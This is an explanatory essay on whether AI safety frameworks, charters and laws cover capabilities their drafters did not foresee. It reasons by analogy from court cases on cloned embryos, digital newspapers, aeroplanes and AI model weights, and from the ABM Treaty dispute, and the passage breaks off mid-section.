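# Whether AI governance charters and lab commitments cover capabilities their drafters did not foresee

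## The documents, who reads them, and what counts as covering a new capability

AI governance consists of laws, company policies and international agreements meant to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. The drafters of these texts usually have to describe systems that do not exist yet. When a developer later builds a model with an ability the drafters never considered, or one they expected to look different, somebody has to decide whether the text covers it.

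In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its safety policy called for at the model's level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the policy's wording was ambiguous, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

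### Five kinds of text

A charter is a founding document that states an organisation's purpose and the principles it commits to follow. A safety framework is narrower in scope. It is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Companies also make pledges to governments, legislatures pass statutes, and states conclude treaties. These texts can use nearly the same words but be backed by quite different parties.

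| Text | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | Who has the last word on its meaning | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The organisation's founders or board | Usually nobody outside, unless the charter has some legal force | The board | The board |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer, and a public authority where a statute makes the framework binding | The developer, or a court where such a statute applies | The developer |
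| Pledge to a government | Companies and governments together | Nobody, by legal means | Nobody; each signatory reads it for itself | The signatories, by making a new pledge |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and prosecutors, sometimes private claimants | The courts | The legislature |
| Treaty | States | The other parties, by protest, retaliation or withdrawal | The parties together, or a tribunal they have accepted | The parties, by agreement |

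The rows overlap in practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, and four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published such frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The pledge gave governments no way to compel the rest to publish.

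Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a violation can cost millions of dollars. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the companies' voluntary policies. Developers still choose most of what goes into their frameworks. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, complains that companies grade their own work against standards they also write, which it considers largely inadequate.

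The phrase "catastrophic risk" can cover different harms in different documents. California's SB 53 defines it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A footnote in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the phrase its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred people would exceed SB 53's threshold but might well not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

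### The if-then form

Most safety frameworks use a structure that Holden Karnofsky called the if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development until it does. The level of capability that triggers this requirement is called the threshold.

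Karnofsky worked through the case of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. In his example, a developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model. Nobody can test for this capability directly, because that would involve building the weapon, so developers give the model easier tasks, such as biology questions. They can also leave a margin by acting when the results suggest that the capability is near.

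Part of the attraction is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same commitment. It requires little more than testing unless the capability appears. But a commitment about one capability contains no instructions for a different one. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm", in a passage quoted by METR. A capability that leads to harm by another path would not trigger the commitments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly keeps thresholds ahead of the technology by requiring signatories to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached, but signatories still have to think of the risk in order to define it.

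### A scooter at the park gate

Lawyers' standard example for problems like this is a rule against vehicles in a park, which the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced in 1958. As Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart wanted to show that a general rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Schauer thinks Hart took the idea from a 1931 American case about whether an aeroplane counted as a vehicle under a law on stolen vehicles.

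Suppose a town council put up the sign in 1950 and a visitor now arrives on an electric scooter. The councillors pictured cars and motorcycles. These are the rule's expected applications, the particular things its drafters thought their words would cover. The meaning of "vehicle" is a separate question, so the sign may cover scooters even though no councillor had them in mind. *Original Expected Applications Redux* (Solum 2023) draws the same distinction in American constitutional law. The people who adopted the right to bear "arms" in 1791 may have thought only of muskets, flintlock pistols and swords. But if the word meant weapons that one person can carry, it covered revolvers as soon as they were invented.

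Solum does not treat expectations as binding, for several reasons. Drafters make mistakes about the consequences of their own words. Different participants expected different things, many expected nothing in particular, and there is no agreed method for combining their beliefs. They also ratified only the text. He still treats expectations as strong evidence of meaning. If everyone who voted for the park sign assumed that prams would be allowed, a reading of "vehicle" that keeps prams out is probably mistaken.

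Whether a scooter is a vehicle is debatable, because the word is vague enough that a competent English speaker could say yes or no. A rule has a real gap, by contrast, when no fair reading of its words covers the new thing, even if the drafters might have been glad to include it. *Micromobility Vehicles in the Park* (Smith 2025) describes such a gap. Segway lobbied American states for its own legal category, and the resulting definitions use generic language but in effect describe only Segways. When electric scooters appeared, many of the states that regulated them wrote a new definition and left the Segway one unchanged.

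A rule's wording can also cover a new object but produce an absurd result. Smith reports that South Carolina's regulators at one point informally concluded that electric scooters were motor vehicles and had to be registered, but that nobody could register one. Riders therefore could not use public roads, even at a crossing.

In such a case, the choice is between interpretation, which means deciding what the existing words mean, and amendment, which means changing them. The US National Park Service had to make that choice about scooters. Its regulations kept motor vehicles mostly to roads and parking areas, and defined them as all self-propelled or electrically powered vehicles except electric bicycles, snowmobiles and motorised wheelchairs. In its proposed rule *Powered Micromobility Devices* (2025), the agency accepted that this definition was "broad enough" to include scooters, although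 an average car weighs 4,303 pounds and most of the devices weigh less than 50. It disliked that the rules kept scooters off paved paths, where they would do little damage, and allowed them by default on roads full of much faster and heavier traffic.

The National Park Service proposed new text in January 2025, invited public comment, and finished about nineteen months later, in August 2026, with a rule that lets park superintendents designate places for e-scooters, as Richards reported in *National Park Service whizzes ahead with e-scooter regs* (2026). The agency could instead have announced that "motor vehicle" had only ever meant cars and trucks, but the definition already contained three written exceptions, so a fourth, unwritten one would have been hard to defend.

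AI developers can amend their policies much faster. Anthropic, which describes its policy as a "living document", issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company that can revise its policy in weeks has little excuse for stretching old wording to cover a new model, and critics can fairly expect it to revise the policy before releasing the model. But easy revision also weakens the policy's commitments, because readers cannot rely on them lasting. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic declined to follow those recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could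 end up setting the pace.

### Reading by words and reading by purpose

Two approaches to interpretation dominate in American courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023). Judges who take a textual approach decide what a law covers by what its words mean in context, regardless of the uses its drafters had in mind. Judges who take a purposive approach decide by what the law was meant to achieve, within the limits of what its words can mean. Both groups claim to carry out the legislature's will, and they consult many of the same materials, including dictionaries and the debates and papers that show what the drafters intended.

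The main worry about textual reading is loopholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* recounts an English case, *Garner v Burr*, about a man who fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind his tractor. The law forbade the use of a vehicle without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the acquittal because iron wheels damage a road whether they are on a coop or a cart. The Lord Chief Justice still applied the word "vehicle", holding that the coop was one for the purposes of that Act. The magistrates had a point too, because people should be able to tell in advance what they can be punished for.

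Reading a rule literally can also make it cover too much. Lon Fuller, Hart's American opponent in the 1958 debate, imagined a station that bans sleeping to deter people who might try to live there. A tired businessman who nods off while waiting for a late train has broken the rule as worded. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. Schauer thinks this goes too far. He points to another of Fuller's examples, a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. The truck raises doubts only because it is a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant poppies instead, no one would have consulted the rule, so its words must mean something before anyone considers their purpose.

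Purposive reading has a different weakness, which is that readers can present their own wishes as the drafters'. The scooter may enter the park if the council wanted quiet, but perhaps not if it wanted to protect people on foot. If the council left no record of its purpose, whoever picks the purpose largely decides the result. The Congressional Research Service says judges may not simply substitute their own policy views for the legislature's. That substitution is hard to detect when the purpose is stated broadly enough. One aim of Anthropic's policy is that the benefits of its models should exceed their costs, which someone could cite as a reason to release almost any model or to withhold it.

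Both worries grow when the reader also wrote the document and would pay for the safeguards. Unlike a court, which did not write the statute it interprets and gains nothing from the answer, a developer reading its own framework drafted the words, knows privately what it meant by them, and has a product waiting to be released.

### Three ways of being unforeseen

Nobody imagined some capabilities when these documents were drafted, just as nobody in 1791 imagined the revolver. The drafting record then doesn't mention the capability, and the text's silence doesn't show that the drafters meant to exclude it, so readers have only the text's words and purpose to go on. Drafters can try to provide for unforeseen capabilities. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, reserves its highest level, "Critical", for capabilities that risk a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent".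 But OpenAI applies its levels only to categories it already tracks, which in December 2025 were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

The drafters knew about other capabilities but put them in no category. METR found that frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, while only some cover models that copy themselves across servers or manipulate people on a large scale. Meta's framework listed cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not automated AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all listed. Such an omission is evidence that a framework does not cover the capability, because the drafters could have included it and probably chose not to. A purposive reader who argues that the framework covers it anyway has to show why that choice should not count against this reading.

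In the remaining case, a capability the drafters named arrives in an unexpected form or at an unexpected speed. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its earlier pace for reasons plausibly linked to automation. A model that did nine tenths of the research while progress ran at one and a half times the old rate would meet neither test, though it is plainly the kind of capability the threshold was about.

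Capabilities can also develop so quickly that no one has a good way to measure them yet. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it was applying its "High" cybersecurity level without definitive evidence that the model had reached it. The framework clearly covered hacking, so the uncertainty was about the model's abilities, and OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

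### Four questions for every case

A park sign, a treaty and a company's safety framework can all face the same four questions.

1. What do the words reach? This includes any scope clause, the part of a text that fixes which systems, actors or risks it applies to, and it separates a vague term from a real gap.
2. What was the purpose, and how does anyone know it? A statement of aims in the text is better evidence than an explanation that the author offers once a dispute has begun.
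3. Who decides? The answer may be a court, the parties jointly, or the company whose product is at stake.
4. How easily can the authors change the text? Where amendment is quick, a strained interpretation is harder to excuse; where it is close to impossible, interpretation may be the only way to keep the text in use.

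## Cloned embryos and the courts' tests for technology a statute did not foresee

In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and nobody then knew how to make a human embryo any other way. Six years later, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement. They removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, put in the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep, and prompted the egg to divide. This process uses no sperm, so fertilisation never begins. By 2001 researchers hoped to make human embryos the same way, as a source of stem cells, and it was unclear whether they needed a licence.

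Bruno Quintavalle, leader of the anti-abortion group ProLife Alliance, asked the High Court to rule that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. A win would have left cloning unregulated. Parliament would then have had to pass a new Act to regulate it, according to BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning*. Gillott (2001), in *Phoney debate about cloning*, suggested that this might force Parliament to reopen the main sections of the old Act, as anti-abortion campaigners had long hoped.

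### Three rulings and an emergency Act

Mr Justice Crane ruled for Quintavalle on 15 November 2001. The government had asked him to read a few extra words into the definition, so that it required complete fertilisation only for embryos created by fertilisation. He thought this amounted to rewriting the Act. He said he reached that view with some reluctance, because it left cloned embryos outside the licensing system.

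After the ruling, no statute clearly stopped a doctor from placing a cloned embryo in a woman. The government appealed and introduced a Bill to ban human reproductive cloning. The minister who introduced it on 26 November described it as short and limited to that aim (Hansard, 2001). The House of Lords passed it that day without amendment, and it became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the ruling. The Act made it an offence to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Research on cloned embryos stayed unregulated while the government waited for its appeal, according to a BioNews chronology of the case.

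So Parliament could amend the law in under three weeks, but only on the point nearly everyone agreed about. The emergency Act's wording also presupposed that something can be an embryo without fertilisation. That supports the government's reading a little, but what Parliament called an embryo in 2001 is weak evidence of what it meant by the word in 1990.

The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002. According to the case digest *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, its judges were willing to adopt a "strained" reading if the words could bear it without reaching breaking point and if it was plainly necessary to carry out Parliament's intention. They found that intention in the Act's policy of strictly controlling, for ethical reasons, how embryos were created and used. Quintavalle then took the case to the House of Lords, whose senior judges, the Law Lords,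 served as the country's highest court. All five who heard it ruled against him in March 2003.

### Lord Wilberforce's test

The Law Lords took their test from an earlier case about nurses. The Abortion Act 1967 protected people from prosecution "when a pregnancy is terminated by a registered medical practitioner". Every method in use in 1967 was surgical. In the 1970s hospitals began to use a drug, prostaglandin, that brings on contractions over a period of up to thirty hours. A doctor inserted a thin tube into the womb, but a nurse could then start the pump that delivered the drug, adjust the flow and replenish it while the doctor was on call. The Royal College of Nursing wanted to know whether its members were committing a crime. In *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981), the House of Lords decided by three to two that they were not.

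Lord Wilberforce was one of the two dissenters. He started from the presumption that Parliament directs its policy at the state of affairs it knows about. When something new appears, a court has to decide whether it falls within that policy, and he explained how:

1. Ask whether the new thing is of the same kind as the things Parliament made its policy for. If it is, the court may hold that the Act covers it.
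2. Ask whether the Act has a clear purpose that the court can fulfil only by extending the Act to the new thing. This is a separate ground for holding that the Act covers it.
3. Ask how strict the Act is. Courts should be less willing to extend an Act that Parliament meant to be restrictive, and much less willing if the new thing is "different in kind or dimension" from the old.
4. Do not ask what Parliament would have done if it had known. If the answer is not in the terms of the Act, the law has a gap, and judges may not fill it.

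Wilberforce thought the nurses were outside the Act on this test. Parliament had wanted to keep unqualified people from performing the existing operations, so it had given the job to doctors. A method in which nurses administered the drug that ended the pregnancy introduced "a new dimension". The subject divided the country, and he thought judges should add nothing to what Parliament had fairly authorised. He also pointed out that four other Acts used a wider formula, which allowed for "a person acting in accordance with the directions" of a doctor. Parliament had left that formula out of this Act, and he thought it had done so deliberately.

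Lord Diplock, in the majority, thought the same Act had a different purpose, which was to broaden the grounds for lawful abortion and ensure that abortions were done skilfully and hygienically. Because the Act required treatment in a hospital or an approved clinic, except in emergencies, he inferred that Parliament expected ordinary hospital teamwork, in which a doctor stays in charge and nurses do their usual work. He also argued that "terminated" had to refer to the whole course of treatment, because otherwise everybody who took part in the one or two per cent of treatments that failed would be guilty of a crime.

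Much of the disagreement was about how broadly to describe Parliament's purpose. The drug method fell outside the Act if Parliament wanted doctors to perform abortions themselves, but inside it if Parliament wanted safe treatment under a doctor's control. The main weakness of Wilberforce's test is that it contains no rule for choosing between those descriptions. He was on the losing side, although five of the nine judges who heard the case, counting those in the lower courts, shared his conclusion.

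### Why the Act covered cloned embryos

Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment in *Quintavalle*, adopted the reasoning of Wilberforce's dissent and used it to reach the opposite kind of result. He started with the definition, and read "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when the law began to protect an embryo, not how the embryo had to come into being. The next lines of the Act support him, because they deal with eggs still being fertilised and treat that process as complete when two cells appear. Lord Millett added that the definition was partly circular. If an embryo "means a live human embryo", readers must already know what an embryo is, and in ordinary usage that depends on what the thing is, not how it was made.

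Bingham then turned to Wilberforce's questions. He thought cloned and fertilised embryos were very similar organisms. The main difference was that a cloned embryo, if it developed, would grow into a copy of the person who supplied the nucleus, and he took this as a reason for regulating it. The Act's purpose also supported regulating cloned embryos, because Parliament had banned some practices in the field and required licences for the rest, leaving none uncontrolled.

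Wilberforce's caution about restrictive Acts had less force here than in the nurses' case. The Abortion Act gave a limited permission to do something otherwise criminal, so a wider reading would have loosened the law. A wider reading of the 1990 Act brought more activity under existing controls, and scientists could still apply for a licence to clone embryos for research.

According to E-Law Resources' *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Bingham accepted that he could not ask what Parliament would have done. He asked the related question of whether Parliament could rationally have intended to leave live cloned embryos unregulated if it had known that they were possible, and he thought it could not. This test is harder to meet, because judges could often guess that Parliament would probably have included a new thing, but could only rarely say that leaving it out would make no sense.

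The judgment also relied on the presumption that a statute is "always speaking", meaning that it applies to circumstances that arise after Parliament passes it. According to the case digest *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn treated this as the general rule, with an exception for Acts that deal with one particular problem. The words keep their original meaning but can apply to new things. Bingham's example was an Act about dogs. Judges can never apply it to cats, but they can apply it to an animal that people came to regard as a dog only after Parliament passed the Act. He also cited a judge who decided in the 1970s that a tape recording was a "document", because one of the main functions of a document is to provide information.

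In *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, Quintavalle objected that cloning had been foreseen. The Warnock Report of 1984, which led to the Act, had discussed it, and he thought Parliament had clearly meant to ban it. There is some support for his view in section 3(3)(d) of the Act, which prevented the regulator from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of a cell "of an embryo". The drafters had expected cloning to start from an embryo, but the technique later used started from an unfertilised egg, so the ban did not cover it.

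The Law Lords read the definition of an embryo generously but read the ban on cloning literally, refusing to extend it to eggs. Both choices favoured the government. The best defence of this is that the generous definition was enough to bring the new technique under control, while widening the ban as well would have meant deciding for Parliament that nobody could be licensed to do the research. But both sides had appealed to Parliament's purpose, and the Law Lords had to choose which purpose to follow.

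The regulator soon had to decide whether the same Act covered another new technique, in which scientists put a human nucleus into an animal's egg. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report*, the regulator concluded that the resulting hybrid embryos potentially fell within its remit. The courts' reading kept cloned embryos under regulation until 2008, when Parliament replaced the definition of an embryo with one that does not depend on completed fertilisation and wrote separate rules for hybrids.

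### Why digital editions were not newspapers

Britain charges no value added tax (a tax on sales) on newspapers. News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, argued that this zero rate also applied to its digital editions between August 2010 and December 2016, and sought a refund of more than £35 million. The first tribunal rejected the claim, the second accepted it and the Court of Appeal rejected it. All five judges ruled against the company in the UK Supreme Court's *News Corp v Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2023).

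The claim looked at least as strong as the government's had been in *Quintavalle*. The digital editions had the same or nearly the same content as the printed ones. The zero rate was meant partly to spread news and support informed public debate, and a newspaper on a tablet does that about as well as one on paper.

The judges thought, however, that a printed newspaper is a good and a digital edition is a service, which in the UK Supreme Court's summary is a difference "of kind, not merely degree". They also said, in a passage quoted in Head of Legal's *Is a digital newspaper a newspaper* (2023), that digital editions allowed interactive communication that print could not. In *Quintavalle*, by contrast, the new kind of embryo and the old were nearly the same organism, and only the method of making them differed.

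The second difference was that Parliament could sensibly have left digital editions out. Bingham had found no rational reason to regulate fertilised embryos but not cloned ones. In *News Corp*, the judges held that it was not irrational to tax print and digital newspapers differently, and noted that EU tax law made the same distinction.

The strict EU rules on zero rates counted most heavily. They bound Britain during the years in dispute and allowed it to keep its existing zero rates but not to extend them. Matrix Chambers' *Supreme Court decides that digital newspapers are not newspapers for VAT purposes* describes the categories as frozen as of 1975. Courts also had to interpret such exceptions strictly, as HMRC, the British tax authority, explained in its policy paper on the ruling. The always-speaking presumption lets an old category cover new things, which the EU rules forbade here.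 Because the judges tied their conclusion to those rules, "newspaper" might still cover a digital edition in another British statute.

Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but preferred a simpler method. He would ask only whether the new invention falls within the meaning of the words, read in light of the law's purpose, without separate questions about kind and strictness. In this case, the EU limits and the nature of the law led him to the same answer.

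By the time of the ruling, the government had already changed the law for the future. The UK Supreme Court noted that an order had extended the zero rate to electronic newspapers from May 2020, except those devoted mainly to advertising, audio or video. Those exceptions show one advantage of amendment, since a court that read "newspapers" to include digital editions could hardly have added a rule about how much video they may contain.

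### Aeroplanes and sex discrimination in American courts

American textualist judges would object to starting, as Wilberforce did, from the circumstances the legislature knew about. Their approach can make a statute narrower or wider than its drafters expected.

It made one narrower in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the case Schauer thinks gave Hart the idea for his park rule. A court sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison under a 1919 Act on stolen motor vehicles for having a stolen aeroplane moved from Illinois to Oklahoma. The Act listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, and then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that phrase if it is a vehicle at all. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it was not, because in everyday speech "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land. Justice Holmes added that Congress knew about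 aeroplanes in 1919 and had not mentioned them. He thought people should have fair warning, in ordinary language, of what the law will punish. He also refused to extend the Act by speculating that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft. Wilberforce ruled out the same kind of speculation fifty years later. Congress added aircraft to the Act in 1945.

Holmes's point about warning is a fair criticism of *Quintavalle*. Creating an embryo without a licence was a crime, so the Law Lords' reading exposed scientists to prosecution under a definition that, read literally, did not apply to them. Even a judge, Crane, had read it literally. Nobody was on trial in *Quintavalle*, which made the Law Lords' broad reading easier to accept.

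In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court's textual reading of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 widened the statute's coverage. The Act forbids employers to discriminate because of "sex". Hardly anyone in 1964 expected this to protect gay or transgender employees, but the Court held by six votes to three that it did. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who was attracted to men, has treated him worse because of his sex. He thought that if the words led to that result, it did not matter that the drafters had not imagined it. This is the distinction Solum draws between what words mean and what people expected them to cover.

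Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, accused the majority of reading the words literally instead of in their ordinary sense. A baby stroller is literally a vehicle, he wrote, but no good judge would ban one under the rule forbidding vehicles in the park. He argued that ordinary people in 1964 and since have distinguished sex discrimination from discrimination over sexual orientation. So even judges who agree that only the words count can disagree about a clause that nobody finds obscure. They do agree that a case is not exempt from a rule merely because the drafters failed to foresee it. A developer could not escape a threshold for models that "substantially assist" cyberattacks by showing that its staff had pictured a different kind of assistance.

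### Whether an AI model can be an infringing copy

In November 2025, an English judge had to apply an older statute to an AI model. Getty Images, a photograph agency, had sued Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Press Gazette (2025) reported that Getty dropped the core of its copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It kept a claim for secondary infringement, which concerns importing or dealing in illegal copies that already exist. The standard example would be a crate of pirated tapes. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to show that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this.

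In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the model could be an "article". Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* explains that the word can cover something intangible, such as a downloadable file. This fits the always-speaking presumption well, because a dealer in illegal copies can now send files instead of shipping boxes, with the same harm to the copyright owner.

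But she held that the model was not an infringing copy. Getty had argued that the model counted as one if making its weights in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge required an actual copy. Getty's pictures had influenced the weights during training, but the weights held only learned patterns and had never stored the pictures.

Whether something is a "copy" depends on its relation to another thing, and Parliament's purpose cannot create that relation where it does not exist. This holds even though Getty could fairly argue that Parliament wanted to stop companies from profiting in Britain from unlicensed copying abroad. A new technology has to satisfy every term in a rule, so reading one word generously may not bring the technology under the rule. The result also depended on a technical finding about what this particular model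 contained. A court could reach a different answer under the same words if a model did store recognisable photographs in its weights.

The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). The appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It may change both halves of the ruling. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, thinks the Court of Appeal may decide that Parliament meant the rules on primary infringement to cover intangible copies like these, which would undo the finding about "articles". The firm expects that even if Getty wins, Stability could probably avoid liability by offering the model over the web.

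### Using the test where there is no court

Readers of a safety framework can apply Wilberforce's first step without a judge. Suppose a framework has a threshold for models that help a novice make a biological weapon, and its drafters pictured a chatbot answering questions. A later model operates laboratory equipment for the novice. It gives the same kind of help towards the same harm, so the threshold covers it, just as the 1990 Act covered an embryo that scientists made in a new way. The threshold would not cover a model that can crash financial markets, however dangerous that model may be.

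The second step is harder to apply to a company's framework because it depends on evidence of purpose. The Law Lords had the Warnock Report and the rest of the Act, both of which predated the dispute. Outsiders reading a company's framework may have little more than an introduction and a change log. The nurses' case shows that the answer can depend heavily on how broadly the reader describes the purpose, which is another reason to discount a purpose that a company first states during a dispute. The same caution applies to founding documents, including OpenAI's Charter and its references to artificial general intelligence.

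The third step changes most. Courts read criminal laws narrowly to give people fair warning, and EU law made them read tax exceptions narrowly to stop the exceptions from growing. Neither reason supports a narrow reading of a developer's own safety promise, because the developer chose the words and faces no prison sentence for misjudging them. Contract lawyers often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, and that seems the better starting point for a safety framework. The argument is weaker where a statute such as California's SB 53 attaches penalties to the framework. A developer could then reasonably ask for the fair warning that Holmes thought McBoyle deserved, although it could also have avoided the ambiguity by drafting more clearly.

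Courts may not ask what the drafters would have done, because judges are not the legislature. That reason doesn't apply to a company interpreting its own framework, since the company can change the framework itself. The rule is still useful because it keeps interpretation separate from amendment. If a developer says that it would never have written a threshold to cover its new model, it is describing an amendment it would like to make, and it can make one openly, with a date and a reason. Critics who say that the developer would surely have included some new danger are also asking for an amendment.

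The test still needs a court to apply it. In November 2001 the British government was confident that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos, but a judge ruled that it did not. The government had to defend its reading in two higher courts and ask Parliament for an emergency ban in case it lost. In *Getty*, an independent judge decided what the model's weights contained. A developer can apply all of Wilberforce's questions to its own framework in good faith without anyone else having the power to reject its answers or its account of the facts. It could give an outside reviewer that power and keep the disputed safeguards in place until the reviewer has ruled.

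## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and weapons not yet invented

When states disagree about a treaty they wrote, they often have no court to interpret it. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The United States hoped to test lasers and other new weapons in space. Whether the treaty allowed this depended on a few phrases about technology that the drafters could not yet describe.

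### The Vienna Convention's rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, contains the standard rules for reading treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose (Villiger 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). The context includes the preamble, any annexes, and any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it.

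Article 31 also requires the interpreter to take account of the parties' later agreements about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows how they jointly understand it. Article 32 treats the drafting record as a supplementary means of interpretation. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning found under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

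Later practice counts for much more in interpreting a treaty than it did when English judges decided whether an old statute covered cloned embryos, because the parties to a treaty remain its authors for as long as it is in force. If they all act for years as though it forbids something, they have come close to agreeing that it does.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) reports that the State Department still treated the Convention as the leading authority on treaty law. The Soviet Union joined the Convention in April 1986, six months after the dispute began.

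### What the two governments agreed in 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, which gave both a strong reason not to start a war. A country that could defend itself against missiles would no longer have to fear retaliation, and its rival would probably build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev therefore signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which barred both countries from building a nationwide defence. Each could keep two small sites with at most 100 interceptor missiles per site. In 1974 the two countries agreed to reduce this to one site each.

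The later dispute was mainly about four provisions:

- Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or their parts in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article III bans the deployment of ABM systems except at the permitted sites, which are fixed and on land.
- Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems or components that are based at sea, in the air or in space, or that are mobile on land.
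- Agreed Statement D, which the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signing, deals with future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone created such systems, with components that could replace the interceptors, launchers or radars, "specific limitations" on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

Statement D, in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), has no provision for what either country may do while the discussions continue or if they fail.

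In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence research programme that critics called Star Wars. The possible weapons included lasers, particle beams and interceptors based in space. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of systems that used new physical concepts, and prohibited only their deployment.

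This became known as the broad reading because it gave the two countries broad freedom. The older view, that the treaty banned testing any ABM weapon in space, became the narrow reading. The two readings differed only on systems that used new physical principles, and mainly on those that were mobile or based in space.

| Kind of ABM system | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Testing at agreed ranges; limited deployment | The same |
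| Fixed on land, new physical principles | Testing at agreed ranges; no deployment unless both parties agree | Testing allowed; no deployment unless both parties agree |
| In space or mobile, 1972 technology | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
| In space or mobile, new physical principles | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed; no deployment unless both parties agree |

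McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that this reading "came to light" while officials were examining the treaty to find the limits on SDI research. They wanted more freedom under the treaty and found this reading thirteen years after the signing. That is a reason for suspicion, though an argument found this way can still be sound.

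### The case for the broad reading

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, relied heavily on Statement D. If Article II already covered every system for shooting down missiles, whatever the technology, then Article III already banned deploying new kinds, and the two governments would have had no need for a separate statement about them. They also agreed to discuss "specific limitations" in the future, which suggests that they had not yet agreed on any.

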